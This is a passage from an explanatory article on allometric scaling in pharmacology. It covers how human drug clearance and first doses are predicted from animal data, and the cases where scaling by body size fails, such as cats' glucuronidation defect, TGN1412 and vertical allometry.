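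In real data, leaving out one species at a time can also identify which animal is unusual. *Species Differences in Metabolism of Soluble Epoxide Hydrolase Inhibitor, EC1728* describes an experimental drug that cats cleared fast and dogs slowly. With mice, cats, dogs and horses together, the fit against body weight had an r² of 0.51. Leaving out the cat, which had looked like the exception, barely changed r² (0.54). Leaving out the dog raised it to 0.99, which showed that the dog was the species that didn't fit the trend with weight.

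Excluding a species that doesn't fit the allometric line can greatly change the predicted human clearance. *Prediction of Deoxypodophyllotoxin Disposition in Mouse, Rat, Monkey, and Dog* reports that dogs weighing 8.65 kg cleared an experimental drug at 11 mL/min, while monkeys weighing 3.5 kg cleared it at 113 mL/min. The paper's predicted human clearance of 1,520 mL/min comes from a fit to the mouse, rat and monkey data, without the dog. Scaling from the dog alone with an exponent of 3/4 would have given about 50 mL/min. The prediction therefore assumes that humans handle the drug like the other three species, and it would be about 30 times too high if they handle it like dogs. Mallillin and colleagues advise excluding a species only for a documented biological reason, such as a missing enzyme.

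### The rule of exponents

Simple allometry tends to predict too high a human clearance when the exponent is steep. In 1996 Mahmood and Balian proposed choosing a correction according to the exponent, a procedure that pharmacologists call the rule of exponents. Mahmood (1999), in *Allometric Issues in Drug Development*, gives the cut-offs:

| Exponent from simple allometry | What to do |
|---|---|
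| Below 0.55 | No correction; the prediction may be much too low |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Use simple allometry |
| 0.71 to 1.0 | Correct for lifespan |
| Above 1.0 | Correct for brain weight |
| Above 1.3 | Even the brain-weight correction may fail |

To correct for lifespan, one multiplies each animal's clearance by its maximum lifespan, fits the product against body weight, extends the line to 70 kg, and divides the result by the human lifespan. The brain-weight correction works the same way. Because humans have very large brains and long lives for their size, both corrections normally lower the prediction.

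The drug ST-246, also known as tecovirimat, shows how much this can matter. It is an antiviral for smallpox, so its developers relied heavily on animal work. Amantana, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Pharmacokinetics and Interspecies Allometric Scaling of ST-246, an Oral Antiviral Therapeutic*, gave it by mouth to mice, rabbits, monkeys and dogs. Simple allometry produced an exponent of 1.009 with an R² of 0.98, and a human clearance of 254 litres per hour. With the lifespan correction, the same animal data gave 51. Volunteers who took 400, 600 or 800 mg a day had average clearances of 37.5, 48 and 36.5 litres per hour. The corrected figure was clearly the nearer one, at 7% to 41% above the human values, while the uncorrected figure was five to seven times too high. (These are apparent clearances, meaning clearance divided by the fraction of the swallowed dose that reaches the blood. Tang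 and Mayersohn (2006), who compared predictions for 138 compounds, found no strong evidence that true clearance is easier to predict than apparent clearance.)

This success is weaker support for the rule than it looks. An exponent of 1.009 is above 1.0, so the rule strictly called for brain weight. Amantana and colleagues rounded it to 1.0 and used lifespan. They did not count years in a colony of rabbits, either, but calculated each species' lifespan from its weights in kilograms:

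lifespan = 185.4 × (brain weight)^0.636 × (body weight)^−0.225

So the lifespan correction is largely a milder brain-weight correction. By this formula, the full brain-weight correction would have predicted about 21 litres per hour for ST-246, roughly half the human value. The paper also reports the human results alongside the predictions, so readers cannot treat the choice of correction as a blind test.

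The corrections are also less specific to the drug than they seem. Fitting clearance × lifespan on logarithmic axes gives the same answer as fitting clearance and lifespan separately and multiplying the two lines. Therefore

corrected clearance = simple prediction × (lifespan on the animals' line at 70 kg) / (human lifespan)

and the fraction contains nothing about the drug. Mallillin and colleagues make the same point: each correction multiplies the simple prediction by a constant, and the constant depends on which species are in the panel. The fits for ST-246 imply that a typical 70 kg animal, judging by mice, rabbits, monkeys and dogs, would live about 18 years, against 88 for a human, so the correction divides by five. The lifespans that Mahmood (2021), in *Interspecies Scaling of Antibody–Drug Conjugates (ADC) for the Prediction of Human Clearance*, lists for mice, rats and monkeys lead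 to about 43 years, against 93 for a human. With that panel, the correction only halves the prediction, whatever the drug.

Another problem is that the rule's cut-offs are abrupt: it leaves the prediction unchanged at an exponent of 0.70 but divides it by two, or by five, at 0.71. Mahmood himself warned against applying the rule rigidly near a border, but few panels give an exponent precise enough to show whether it is near one. In the four-species example, the exponent is 0.603, well within the range for simple allometry, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 1.07, which covers nearly every row of the table. Dropping the mouse is enough to move the drug into the lowest band.

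Mahmood calls the use of lifespan and brain weight a mathematical manipulation that may have no physiological meaning. The rule is best understood as a summary of past errors. Steep exponents have tended to go with overprediction, and dividing by a constant has tended to help. That is some reason to use the rule for drugs like those Mahmood and Balian studied, but little reason to trust it for a new kind of drug. Mahmood later found that the lifespan correction does not work for antibodies, even when their exponents lie between 0.71 and 1.0.

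### Scaling from a single species

When only one species is available, there is no line to fit, and pharmacologists assume an exponent instead:

human clearance = animal clearance × (human weight / animal weight)^b

Researchers still use allometric scaling to predict how humans will process a drug. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling to Predict Human Pharmacokinetics*, a study of a candidate drug for Ewing sarcoma (a bone cancer), scales from monkeys with an exponent of 0.75 and also from a fit through three species. The researchers tested each method on the parent compound, mithramycin, and used the one that best matched its existing human data as their main comparator for the new drug.

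A second approach assumes that every species clears the drug at the same fraction of its liver blood flow. If a monkey's liver receives 225 mL of blood per minute and the drug's clearance is 45 mL per minute, the fraction is a fifth. A human liver receives about 1,470 mL per minute, so the predicted human clearance is about 294 mL per minute. For drugs that the liver removes, clearance can't exceed liver blood flow. This method keeps the human prediction within that limit as long as the animal's clearance is below the animal's liver blood flow, whereas a line fitted to body weight can predict a clearance above it.

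In practice the two approaches are close relatives. Hu and Chiu (2009), in *Prediction of Human Drug Clearance Using a Single-Species, Fixed-Exponent Allometric Approach*, pointed out that liver blood flow is itself roughly a power law in body weight, so scaling by blood flow is fixed-exponent scaling under another name. For a 5 kg monkey and a 70 kg human, the methods come down to these multipliers:

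| Method | Multiply the monkey's clearance by | Equivalent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent of 0.75 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| Liver blood flow | 6.5 | 0.71 |
| Fixed exponent of 0.67 | 5.9 | 0.67 |
| Weight with lifespan correction | 3.3 | 0.45 |

The first three hardly differ. The last is about half as large, and Hu and Chiu found that it systematically underestimated human clearance.

The choice of animal can matter much more. Applying an exponent of 0.67 to each animal in the worked example separately gives a human clearance of 143 mL/min from the mouse, 273 from the rat, 88 from the monkey and 147 from the dog. Scaling from one species carries that animal's peculiarities into the prediction, while a fit through several species averages them out.

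The fitted exponent varies widely between drugs. In the data that Mahmood and Balian collected, it averaged 0.78, close to the 3/4 of metabolic theory, but ranged from 0.35 to 1.39. Mahmood concluded that a fixed exponent of 0.75 would produce serious errors and should serve only as a rough guide when data are available from just one species.

Hu and Hayton (2001), in *Allometric scaling of xenobiotic clearance*, suggested instead that random variation could produce this kind of spread in exponents. They gathered published clearances for 115 drugs and other foreign compounds, each measured in at least three species. For 24 of them (21%), clearance showed no correlation with body weight. For the other 91, the exponents averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.16 and a range of 0.29 to 1.2. Hu and Hayton then simulated compounds with a true exponent of 0.75, added random variation to the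 clearances, and fitted lines through a few species at a time. The simulated exponents varied about as widely as the real ones.

If so, a drug's fitted exponent may be mostly noise around a common value, and a fixed exponent could be the better choice. The simulation shows that noise could produce the spread, but it cannot rule out real differences between drugs. The 24 compounds that did not follow body weight at all also need an explanation. With so few species per compound, some correlations may have been too weak to detect.

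### What counts as an accurate prediction

By convention, pharmacologists accept a prediction if the predicted clearance is between half and twice the observed one. A prediction of 100 mL/min passes if the true value is anywhere from 50 to 200 mL/min. A drug's total exposure (the area under its concentration-time curve) equals the dose reaching the blood divided by clearance, so a dose chosen with that prediction could produce anything from half to double the intended exposure. This may be tolerable for a drug with a wide margin between the effective and the harmful dose, but if the margin is narrow, a prediction that meets the criterion could still lead to a harmful dose.

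The twofold limit on prediction error has no deep basis. Mallillin and colleagues explain that the field adopted it because the better methods typically predict human clearance to within about a factor of two. They also use the limit to compare methods, and advise against averaging two predictions that differ by more than that. Instead, they recommend that the modeller look for the reason for the difference and, if none turns up, base the starting dose on the lowest defensible clearance.

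This criterion is too loose to settle the dispute over exponents, because predictions scaled from a monkey with exponents of 0.67 and 0.75 will usually both pass or both fail. Counting successes also doesn't show how large the failures are, since a prediction that is off by a factor of 2.1 counts the same as one off by a factor of 30.

### How well the methods have done

In one of the largest comparisons, Ward and Smith compiled clearances for 103 compounds injected into rats, dogs, monkeys and people. According to Hu and Chiu, fits through two or three species predicted human clearance less well than scaling from a single species by liver blood flow. Monkey data gave the best results. Neither the correlation coefficient nor the exponent could be used to tell in advance which predictions would succeed. Ward and Smith also sorted the drugs into low, moderate and high clearance. The median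 exponent was 0.63 for drugs that three-species allometry put in the right class and 0.80 for those it put in the wrong one. This agrees with the idea behind the rule of exponents, but the two groups overlapped too much for the exponent to be useful in judging whether the prediction for any one drug would fail.

Every method tested put between 62% and 72% of the compounds in the right clearance class. Guessing "low" every time, without any animal data, would have done about as well, because about 70% of the compounds had low clearance in humans. The finer comparisons of predicted and observed values are more informative, and monkey data also gave better predictions there.

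Hu and Chiu added six compounds to this collection, making 109. They divided each drug's clearance in each species by its geometric mean across the four species, which put drugs that are cleared quickly and slowly on a common scale. The 436 points fell around a single line with an exponent of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.71). With the exponent fixed at 0.67, they predicted human clearance best from the monkey, next best from the rat and worst from the dog. Predictions from the monkey were about as accurate as those based on liver blood flow.

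Two features of the study may make the method look better than it is. Hu and Chiu estimated the exponent from data that included the human clearances they then predicted, so the test was not independent. Their main measure, the average fold error, averages the logarithms of the errors, so overpredictions cancel underpredictions. An average near 1 therefore shows that the method has little bias, but individual predictions can still be far off. In one random set of ten drugs, the monkey method had an average fold error of 1.02 but a root-mean-square error of 630 mL/min.

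Hu and Chiu's exponent also differs from Hu and Hayton's pooled value of 0.74, whose 99% confidence interval (0.71 to 0.76) excluded 0.67. Hu and Chiu suggest that the difference comes from the animals sampled, since the earlier data covered 18 species and about five orders of magnitude in weight, while their own covered only four species and two orders of magnitude. Fitted exponents for metabolic rate also change with the range of body sizes in the data.

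Clearance seems easier to predict for drugs that the kidneys excrete. Jansen, Pou Casellas and colleagues (2020), in *Humans are animals, but are animals human enough?*, cite an earlier comparison by Huh and colleagues in which the average error was more than threefold for drugs that the liver removes but only 1.8-fold for drugs that the kidneys excrete. They then searched the literature systematically for 20 drugs that the kidneys excrete and, unlike most studies, predicted animal clearance from human clearance. For each drug they drew a line with a slope of 0.75 through the human clearances, read off the expected clearance for an animal of a given weight, and compared it with the measured value. Most species came close, but rats cleared more than expected, so scaling up from rats would overestimate human clearance.

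The choice of slope may be part of the reason. Hu and Hayton had 21 compounds in their collection that leave the body mainly through the kidneys, and for these the exponent was 0.65, significantly below 0.75. If 0.65 is right, a line with a slope of 0.75 gives small animals too low an expected clearance, and a 0.3 kg rat would appear to clear 1.7 times too much. But mice should then look even worse than rats, and Jansen and colleagues do not single them out, so the rat may have a real peculiarity as well. (An exponent of 0.65 is also lower than the kidney's energy use would suggest.)

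Some of the best results come from antibody–drug conjugates, which are antibodies that carry a cell-killing drug, mostly to tumours. Mahmood had data from mice, rats, monkeys and humans for seven of them. He predicted the clearance of the antibody for all seven and of the antibody with its drug still attached for three, making ten predictions. Simple allometry came within a factor of two for nine of the ten. The worst prediction was 2.58 times the observed value, and the brain-weight correction reduced it to 1.73 times, which brought all ten within a factor of two. But the correction lowers every prediction it is applied to by about a third, however accurate the prediction was, and one of the other corrected predictions was 0.53 times the observed value, just within the twofold limit.

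With only two species, the results for the same products became erratic:

| Animals used | Predictions within a factor of two |
|---|---|
| Mouse, rat and monkey | 9 of 10 |
| Mouse and monkey | 7 of 10 |
| Rat and monkey | 4 of 7 |
| Mouse and rat | 3 of 7 |
| Monkey alone, exponent of 1.0 | 8 of 10 |

A line through only two points can't average out measurement errors, and a line through a mouse and a rat must be extrapolated from 0.25 kg to 70 kg. Scaling from one animal with a fixed exponent gave better predictions than scaling from any pair, because a reasonable assumed slope is more accurate than a poorly measured one. But ten predictions are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

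All of these studies look back at drugs whose human clearance was already known, and most use published data. Mallillin and colleagues warn that researchers publish successful predictions more readily than failures. Simple allometry is therefore probably somewhat less accurate than it appears in the published literature.

### Why equal doses per kilogram are not equal

If clearance grows more slowly than body weight, the same dose in milligrams per kilogram gives a larger animal greater exposure. Exposure equals dose divided by clearance, so when dose grows in proportion to body weight W and clearance grows as W^0.75, exposure grows as W^0.25. A 70 kg person given the same dose per kilogram as a 25 g mouse would then have about seven times the mouse's exposure.

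A notorious example dates from 1962, when researchers in Oklahoma City gave LSD to an elephant called Tusko. They started from a dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram, which cats had tolerated, and multiplied it by the elephant's weight to get 297 mg. Certara, a company that makes software for drug modelling, recounts that the elephant went into continuous seizures within five minutes and died after a little more than an hour. The physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen later used the case to teach scaling. As Healthcare Economist, a blog, reports, he calculated that scaling from a 2.6 kg cat by metabolic rate would have given about 80 mg. (An exponent of exactly 3/4 gives about 50 mg.)

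Scaling by metabolic rate would have avoided giving the elephant several times the cat's equivalent dose, but 80 mg might still have been unsafe. An elephant's brain may be more sensitive to LSD than a cat's, and scaling by body size can't predict that difference.

The same mistake can be made in reverse. Psychedelic Review's *Figuring Out a Mouse-Sized Dose of LSD* notes that a dose from mouse experiments, converted by weight, would be about 3 mg for a person, up to 30 times what researchers normally give volunteers. Small animals need more per kilogram, so the mice did not receive a massive overdose. Veterinarians face the same problem whenever they adapt a drug from one species to another. A small animal given a large animal's dose per kilogram may receive too little, and *The Use of Antibiotics and Antimicrobial Resistance in Veterinary Medicine* warns that too little of an antibiotic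 encourages resistant bacteria.

### Converting an animal dose into a first human dose

For most drugs, developers set the first human dose by scaling according to body surface area, following a 2005 guidance document from the FDA. The procedure starts from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose that caused no detectable harm in an animal study. Each species has a factor Km, its weight divided by its surface area: 3 for the mouse, 6 for the rat, 12 for the monkey, 20 for the dog and 37 for an adult human. The equivalent human dose per kilogram is

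human equivalent dose = NOAEL × (animal Km / human Km)

In an example from Mallillin and colleagues, the NOAEL in monkeys is 15 mg per kilogram. The equivalent human dose is 15 × 12 / 37 = 4.86 mg per kilogram, or 340 mg for a 70 kg person. Dividing by the usual safety factor of ten gives a maximum starting dose of 34 mg. In the same example, the mouse and rat studies each give 57 mg and the dog study gives 76 mg, so the monkey result should generally be used because it is the lowest. Without the surface-area conversion, the monkey's dose per kilogram would have given 105 mg, even after applying the safety factor.

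Some researchers skip the table of factors and use an exponent directly:

human dose per kg = animal dose per kg × (animal weight / human weight)^(1 − 0.67)

With this formula, *Antitumor Effects of Collagen Peptide Nanoemulsion and Nanoliposome* converts 100 mg per kilogram in mice to 7.12 mg per kilogram in a 60 kg human. The Km factors give 8.1 mg per kilogram. Both methods are based on the old surface law, which has an exponent of 2/3. This exponent is more cautious than 3/4 because it gives a larger animal a lower dose.

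A surface-area conversion needs no measurement of clearance at all. It applies the same factors to every drug, so it cannot reflect how quickly any species removes a particular one. Developers who have a clearance prediction can use it instead, by choosing the dose that should give humans an exposure already seen in animals:

dose = target exposure × predicted human clearance

For ST-246, Amantana and colleagues took the lowest exposure among their four species, 9.43 mg·h per litre in the dog, and multiplied it by the corrected clearance of 51.35 litres per hour. This gave a dose of 485 mg, within the range that volunteers had taken. The researchers applied no safety factor because they assumed the animal dose was already well below the harmful level. The uncorrected clearance of 254 litres per hour would have given about 2,400 mg.

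The safety factor has to cover these prediction errors as well as any difference in how sensitive humans are to the drug. If clearance is half the predicted value, exposure doubles and a tenfold margin shrinks to fivefold. A tenfold margin would cover most of the errors in the accuracy studies, but not the full prediction interval from the four-species example. At the interval's lower end, 6 mL/min, exposure would be 18 times higher than planned. For new kinds of antibodies and other high-risk drugs, Mallillin and colleagues therefore recommend also using experiments on human cells and tissues to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and starting the trial at the lower of the two doses.

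## Where body size stops predicting a drug's behaviour

A line fitted to clearance against body weight across species predicts human clearance only if the same processes remove the drug in every species and change smoothly with size. Most failures have one of four causes: a species may eliminate the drug by a different route, the route may reach capacity so that clearance depends on the dose, two species may respond differently to the same concentration, or a patient's organs may be immature or ageing. A later section covers whether circuits in small and large networks meet the same condition.

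### A different route of elimination

Most mammals dispose of aspirin and paracetamol partly by glucuronidation, in which a liver enzyme attaches a sugar acid to the drug, making it easier to excrete. Domestic cats can hardly do this, so they clear both drugs slowly and are very sensitive to them. *Evolution of a Major Drug Metabolizing Enzyme Defect in the Domestic Cat* calls this deficiency perhaps the best-known "species defect", meaning that a pathway common to most species is essentially absent in one or a few.

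Scaling by body size predicts a dose of aspirin that is dangerously high for a cat. With an exponent of 3/4, a 4 kg cat has 20% of the weight of a 20 kg dog but should have 30% of its clearance, so it should need 1.5 times as much aspirin per kilogram. But total clearance is the sum of the clearances by separate routes, so losing a route lowers the total. If glucuronidation supplied 80% of the expected clearance (an invented figure), a cat without it would have only a fifth of that clearance. The half-life would be five times as long, and repeated doses would build up to five times the intended concentration.

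Liver enzymes from animals of similar weight can break down a drug at very different rates. *Pharmacokinetic profile of oral and subcutaneous administration of paracetamol in the koala* reports how much paracetamol the glucuronidating enzymes in liver extracts from four species removed in an hour. Extract from brush-tailed possums removed 32%, from dogs 10% and from koalas 5%. Extract from cats, which weigh about as much as brush-tailed possums, removed no obvious amount.

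The defect affects only some drugs, and *Comparative Veterinary Psychopharmacology in Dogs and Cats* (2026) warns against assuming that cats clear every drug slowly or always need lower doses. For instance, cats cleared the experimental drug EC1728 about as fast as their weight predicts.

Humans can also be the species that doesn't fit the scaling. Benoxaprofen, a painkiller that came off the market in 1982, had a half-life of under ten hours in rats and dogs but 20 to 30 hours in healthy young adults. Mallillin and colleagues attribute the difference to slower glucuronidation and different handling by the kidneys, and consider it a textbook failure of scaling by weight. The rat data are weak evidence of a failure, because if half-life scales with an exponent of 1/4, it should be about four times as long in a human as in a 0.25 kg rat, and six hours in the rat would predict about 25 hours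 in a person. The dog data are better evidence, because scaling up from a 10 kg dog multiplies the half-life by only 1.6 and predicts at most about 16 hours, less than the 20 to 30 observed.

Other drugs depend on a transporter, a protein that carries them into liver cells. If entry is the slowest step, the transporter sets the clearance, and faster enzymes inside the cell make little difference. This is the case for bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, which enters human liver cells through the transporters OATP1B1 and OATP1B3. OATP1B1 also largely determines exposure to rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Mice and rats have a related transporter, OATP1B2. *Insights into Transport Function of the Murine Organic Anion-Transporting Polypeptide OATP1B2* (2025) compares it with the human transporters in cultured cells, because early drug development relies on rodents, whose transporter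 may work at a different speed from the human ones.

People who inherit a less active form of the transporter OATP1B1 have much higher exposure to rosuvastatin at the same dose. If transporter activity can change exposure that much between two people of equal weight, a regression on weight is very unlikely to capture the difference between a rat and a human.

### Elimination that reaches capacity

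As a drug's concentration rises, the enzymes that remove it fill up and the amount removed levels off:

rate of removal = Vmax × C / (Km + C)

C is the drug's concentration, Vmax is the maximum rate of removal, and Km is the concentration at which removal runs at half that rate. Clearance is the rate of removal divided by C, which equals Vmax / (Km + C), so it falls as the concentration rises.

Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, saturates its enzymes at ordinary doses. Take a patient with a Vmax of 500 mg per day and a Km of 5 mg per litre, which are realistic values for an adult. With regular dosing the concentration settles where removal equals the daily dose:

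| Daily dose (mg) | Steady concentration (mg/L) | Clearance (L/day) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.5 | 40 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 450 | 45 | 10 |

Raising the dose by half, from 300 to 450 mg a day, multiplies the concentration by six. At 500 mg a day, the concentration keeps rising instead of levelling off.

An allometric line uses one clearance per species, but this patient's clearance changes with dose and would be 100 litres per day at very low doses. Scaling Vmax and Km separately makes more sense. Vmax should rise with body size because it depends on how much enzyme the body contains. Km depends on how tightly the enzyme binds the drug, and there is no reason for that to change with size. Even then, patients differ enough that Mallillin and colleagues recommend estimating both values from patients' own data.

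Antibodies can saturate their own target. When an antibody binds to a receptor on a cell, the cell may swallow and destroy the pair, which removes some of the drug. Pharmacologists call this target-mediated drug disposition. It adds a second term to the clearance:

clearance = CL₀ + Vmax / (Km + C)

CL₀ is the slow, steady breakdown that all antibodies undergo, and the second term is removal by the target. Suppose CL₀ is 0.2 litres per day and the target adds 1 litre per day when the concentration is very low, for a total clearance of 1.2 litres per day. At a concentration nine times Km, the target adds only 0.1 litres per day, and the total falls to 0.3. Safety studies in monkeys use high doses, so they may measure mainly CL₀. Volunteers in a first trial receive very little drug and may clear it several times faster than predicted from the monkey data.

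The steady part of clearance scales well with body weight. Mallillin and colleagues give typical exponents of 0.8 to 0.9 for it, and monkey data usually predict the human value. The part caused by binding to the target depends on how much of the target a species makes and how quickly it replaces it, and body weight predicts neither. In some species, the drug cannot bind the target at all. Eculizumab blocks C5, a protein of the human immune system, but does not bind the rodent version, so rodent studies cannot show how binding to the target affects the drug's clearance. Developers relied on tests in human samples and in monkeys.

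### The same exposure, a different effect

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. In 2006, six healthy volunteers received 1/500 of the highest dose that had caused no detectable harm in monkeys. All six developed a life-threatening cytokine storm, a flood of inflammatory signals. Monkeys and humans carry CD28 on different sets of T cells, so the monkeys did not have this reaction.

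The safety margin was ample by the usual rules. Converting the monkey dose by surface area divides it by about three, which leaves a margin of more than 160-fold, while the customary margin is tenfold. Scaling from a 5 kg monkey to a 70 kg human would cut the dose per kilogram 500-fold only if the exponent were about −1.4. Humans would then have to clear far less antibody in total than monkeys do, and the resulting dose would still be the one that put the volunteers in intensive care.

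Thalidomide harmed people through a mechanism that differs between species. From 1957 to 1961, companies sold it as a sedative and a remedy for nausea, and an estimated 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs. The rodents in the original safety studies were largely resistant, whereas rabbits and primates are sensitive. The drug binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Cereblon's structure differs between species, and in sensitive species the cell then destroys proteins that the embryo needs. Regulators later began to require reproductive safety tests in two species, which helps only if one of them shares the relevant biology with humans.

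The antiviral fialuridine looked safe in several animal species, but in a 1993 trial it caused liver failure, and five patients died and two needed transplants. According to Mallillin and colleagues, a human-specific transporter lets the drug into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, where it becomes part of their DNA. Tests on more animals without that transporter would also have made the drug look safe.

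Bosentan's clearance is hard to scale because of how the drug enters liver cells, and its toxicity also differs between species, since it can damage the human liver but not the rat's. *Exploring BSEP inhibition-mediated toxicity with a mechanistic model of drug-induced liver injury* uses simulations to test explanations for this difference. Bosentan blocks uptake transporters differently in the two species, but removing that block from the simulated rat did not produce liver damage. The paper therefore suggests that rats are protected because they have fewer toxic bile acids. This explanation is still tentative because the model predicted far less toxicity in humans than doctors have seen.

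### Infants and old people

An infant's liver and kidneys are immature as well as small. The enzyme CYP3A4, which breaks down many drugs, matures over roughly the first year of life, while CYP1A2 and CYP2D6 follow courses of their own. A power law in weight fitted to adults therefore tends to predict too high a clearance for newborns. Modellers correct this by multiplying the size term by a maturation function:

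clearance = adult clearance × (W / 70)^0.75 × A^h / (T^h + A^h)

W is weight in kilograms. A is postmenstrual age, which is counted from the mother's last period and is about 40 weeks at full-term birth. T is the age at which the organ reaches half its mature function for its size, and h sets how abruptly the organ matures. The last factor starts near 0 and approaches 1 as the child grows up.

With T = 48 weeks and h = 3.4, which are close to published estimates for filtration by the kidneys, the formula gives:

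| | Newborn, 3.5 kg | One-year-old, 10 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.106 | 0.232 |
| Maturation term | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Clearance, as a share of the adult's | 3.7% | 21% |
| Clearance per kilogram, relative to the adult | 0.74 | 1.47 |

Per kilogram, the newborn needs about a quarter less drug than an adult, and the one-year-old needs nearly 50% more than an adult. No single exponent can describe both children, because the newborn needs less than a dose proportional to body weight and the one-year-old needs more.

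The function is difficult to estimate. Babies gain weight as they mature, so the effects of size and age are hard to separate in a small set of patients. Modellers therefore often fix the exponent at 0.75. Each enzyme also needs its own T and h, and data are scarcest for the youngest infants.

Ageing can lower clearance again with little change in weight. In elderly patients, whose kidneys filter less, the half-life of benoxaprofen rose to 100 hours or more. The drug built up to several times the concentration found in younger adults, and elderly patients made up a disproportionate share of the deaths linked to it.

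### Vertical allometry

Sometimes the clearance rates of animals fall on a line when plotted against body weight, but the human rate lies far below it. Pharmacologists call this vertical allometry, because the human point seems to have dropped straight down the graph. The sedative diazepam and the blood thinner warfarin are standard examples. Humans clear both very slowly, and human plasma proteins bind almost all of each drug.

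Binding matters because only unbound drug can reach the enzymes. In the liver model described earlier, binding makes a large difference only for drugs that the enzymes break down slowly. If 10% of such a drug is free in rat plasma but only 1% in human plasma, human clearance will be about a tenth of the value scaled up from rats, even if the enzymes themselves scale as predicted.

This agrees with *A global examination of allometric scaling for predicting human drug clearance* (Tang and Mayersohn, 2006), which examined 138 compounds and called vertical allometry large if the prediction was more than 1,000% too high, or over 11 times the true value. Every drug that met this threshold had very low human clearance. This is partly arithmetic, though, because if humans already clear a drug at close to the liver's blood flow, there is little room for an elevenfold overprediction.

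Tang and Mayersohn proposed two warning signs that developers can check before any human takes the drug:

- The unbound fraction in rat plasma is more than five times that in human plasma.
- The calculated log P is above 2, meaning that the drug should be over 100 times more concentrated in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water.

Elimination by metabolism is a further hint. The first sign has a clear mechanism. The second is less specific, since many ordinary drugs are that oily. Both came from a qualitative review of known failures, so they still need testing on new drugs.

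A correction uses the same ratio of unbound fractions, R:

human clearance = 33.35 × (a / R)^0.770

The answer is in mL per minute, and a is the coefficient of the animal line. Tang and Mayersohn developed the formula from 61 sets of animal data. Surprisingly, it uses the line's coefficient but not the drug's own exponent. For the four-species example in the previous section, a is 8.5 and simple allometry gave 110 mL per minute. The formula gives 174 if binding is the same in rats and humans, and about 30 if the rat's unbound fraction is ten times the human one.

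Reboxetine, an antidepressant, provided an outside test of the new formula while the paper was being revised. Its unbound fraction is 0.17 in rats and 0.02 in humans, so R is 8.5. Simple allometry overpredicted human clearance 15-fold and the rule of exponents ninefold, while the new formula was off by a factor of two. The result is encouraging but covers only one drug.

The clearance of UCN-01, an experimental cancer drug, was much harder to predict. Its half-life in patients exceeded 200 hours, and human plasma bound it far more tightly than animal plasma did. Tang and Mayersohn (2006), in *On the observed large interspecies overprediction of human clearance*, report that simple allometry overpredicted its clearance about 5,000-fold and the rule of exponents about 1,750-fold. The binding formula reduced the second error by a factor of about 20, but its prediction was still nearly 90 times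 too high. Tang and Mayersohn expect a better measurement of the unbound fraction to help, but this is difficult when almost all of the drug is bound. If the true fraction is 0.02% and the laboratory records 0.1%, R is wrong by a factor of five.

Developers now tend to use the correction for binding alongside other methods. *Results from a first-in-human study of dersimelagon* lists five allometric estimates of human clearance, two of which include this correction.

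### Animals larger than those measured

Veterinarians sometimes have to dose a horse or a camel using data from much smaller animals. Mahmood, Martinez and Hunter (2006), in *Interspecies allometric scaling. Part I*, tested how well this works for 12 drugs with known clearances in large species. They fitted lines mainly to mice, rats, rabbits, monkeys and dogs. All eight predictions for humans came within a factor of two. For horses, donkeys, mules, camels and cattle, including calves, only 10 of 26 did. The errors went both ways:

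| Drug | Species | Weight (kg) | Observed clearance (mL/min) | Predicted clearance (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cefoperazone | Human | 70 | 74 | 79 |
| | Calf | 80 | 653 | 85 |
| | Horse | 415 | 4,981 | 220 |
| Theophylline | Human | 70 | 45 | 42 |
| | Goat | 30 | 267 | 23 |
| | Camel | 375 | 2,288 | 123 |
| Caffeine | Human | 70 | 98 | 71 |
| | Donkey | 270 | 221 | 422 |
| | Camel | 365 | 82 | 528 |

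Extrapolating far beyond the body weights in the data may explain some of these errors, but not all of them. A horse or camel weighs 30 to 50 times as much as a dog, whereas a human weighs only about seven times as much. Yet an 80 kg calf, which is only slightly heavier than a human, clears the antibiotic cefoperazone nearly nine times as fast. The prediction for theophylline was also more than tenfold too low in the goat, which weighs less than a human.

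Differences in biology probably account for much of the error. The large animals are herbivores, whereas mice, rats, dogs and monkeys are not, and diet can influence how animals metabolize and excrete drugs. What makes up body weight also differs between species. Rumen contents account for 13% of a sheep's weight, and fleece and pelt for almost 12%, though these percentages are too small to explain tenfold errors. Asian elephants convert the painkiller ketoprofen between its two mirror-image forms in the opposite direction from most species.

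The corrections that help with human predictions did not help here. For the diuretic furosemide in horses, the line fitted to small animals predicted a clearance of 2,730 mL per minute. The true value was 6,450, and the brain-weight correction raised the prediction to 24,057. Adding one large species to the fit usually improved predictions, but it could also make them worse. A fit to data from a dog, a goat and a camel predicted a theophylline clearance for a horse that was over nine times too high, because camels clear theophylline so quickly.

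In *Interspecies allometric scaling*, Martinez, Mahmood and Hunter (2006) used organ weights from 28 species, from mouse to elephant, to study extrapolation without differences in metabolism. Across all 28 species, the exponent relating heart weight to body weight was 0.98. When they used only cattle, buffalo, giraffe and zebra, it fell to 0.10, because these four species are too similar in weight to determine the slope reliably. The line fitted to those four predicted a human heart about 12 times too heavy.

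Martinez and colleagues also corrupted one point at a time in a set of five species that otherwise lay perfectly on a line. Doubling the elephant's kidney weight raised the prediction for a 1,000 kg animal by 37%, while doubling the mouse's lowered it by only 4%. R² stayed above 0.99 in both cases. They therefore advise including several species close in weight to the animal of interest.

### Modelling each process separately

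The main alternative is a physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model. It represents the body as organs connected by blood flow, and tracks the amount of drug in each. For an organ that does not eliminate the drug, a common equation is

V × dC/dt = Q × (C_in − C / K)

V is the organ's volume, Q is the blood flow through it, C is the concentration in the tissue and C_in is the concentration in the arriving blood. K is the ratio of tissue to blood concentration at equilibrium. The left side is the rate at which drug builds up in the organ, and the right side is the rate at which it arrives minus the rate at which it leaves. The equations for the liver and kidneys have an extra term for elimination. To change species, the modeller replaces each volume, flow and enzyme activity with that species' own value, so the processes no longer have to share one exponent.

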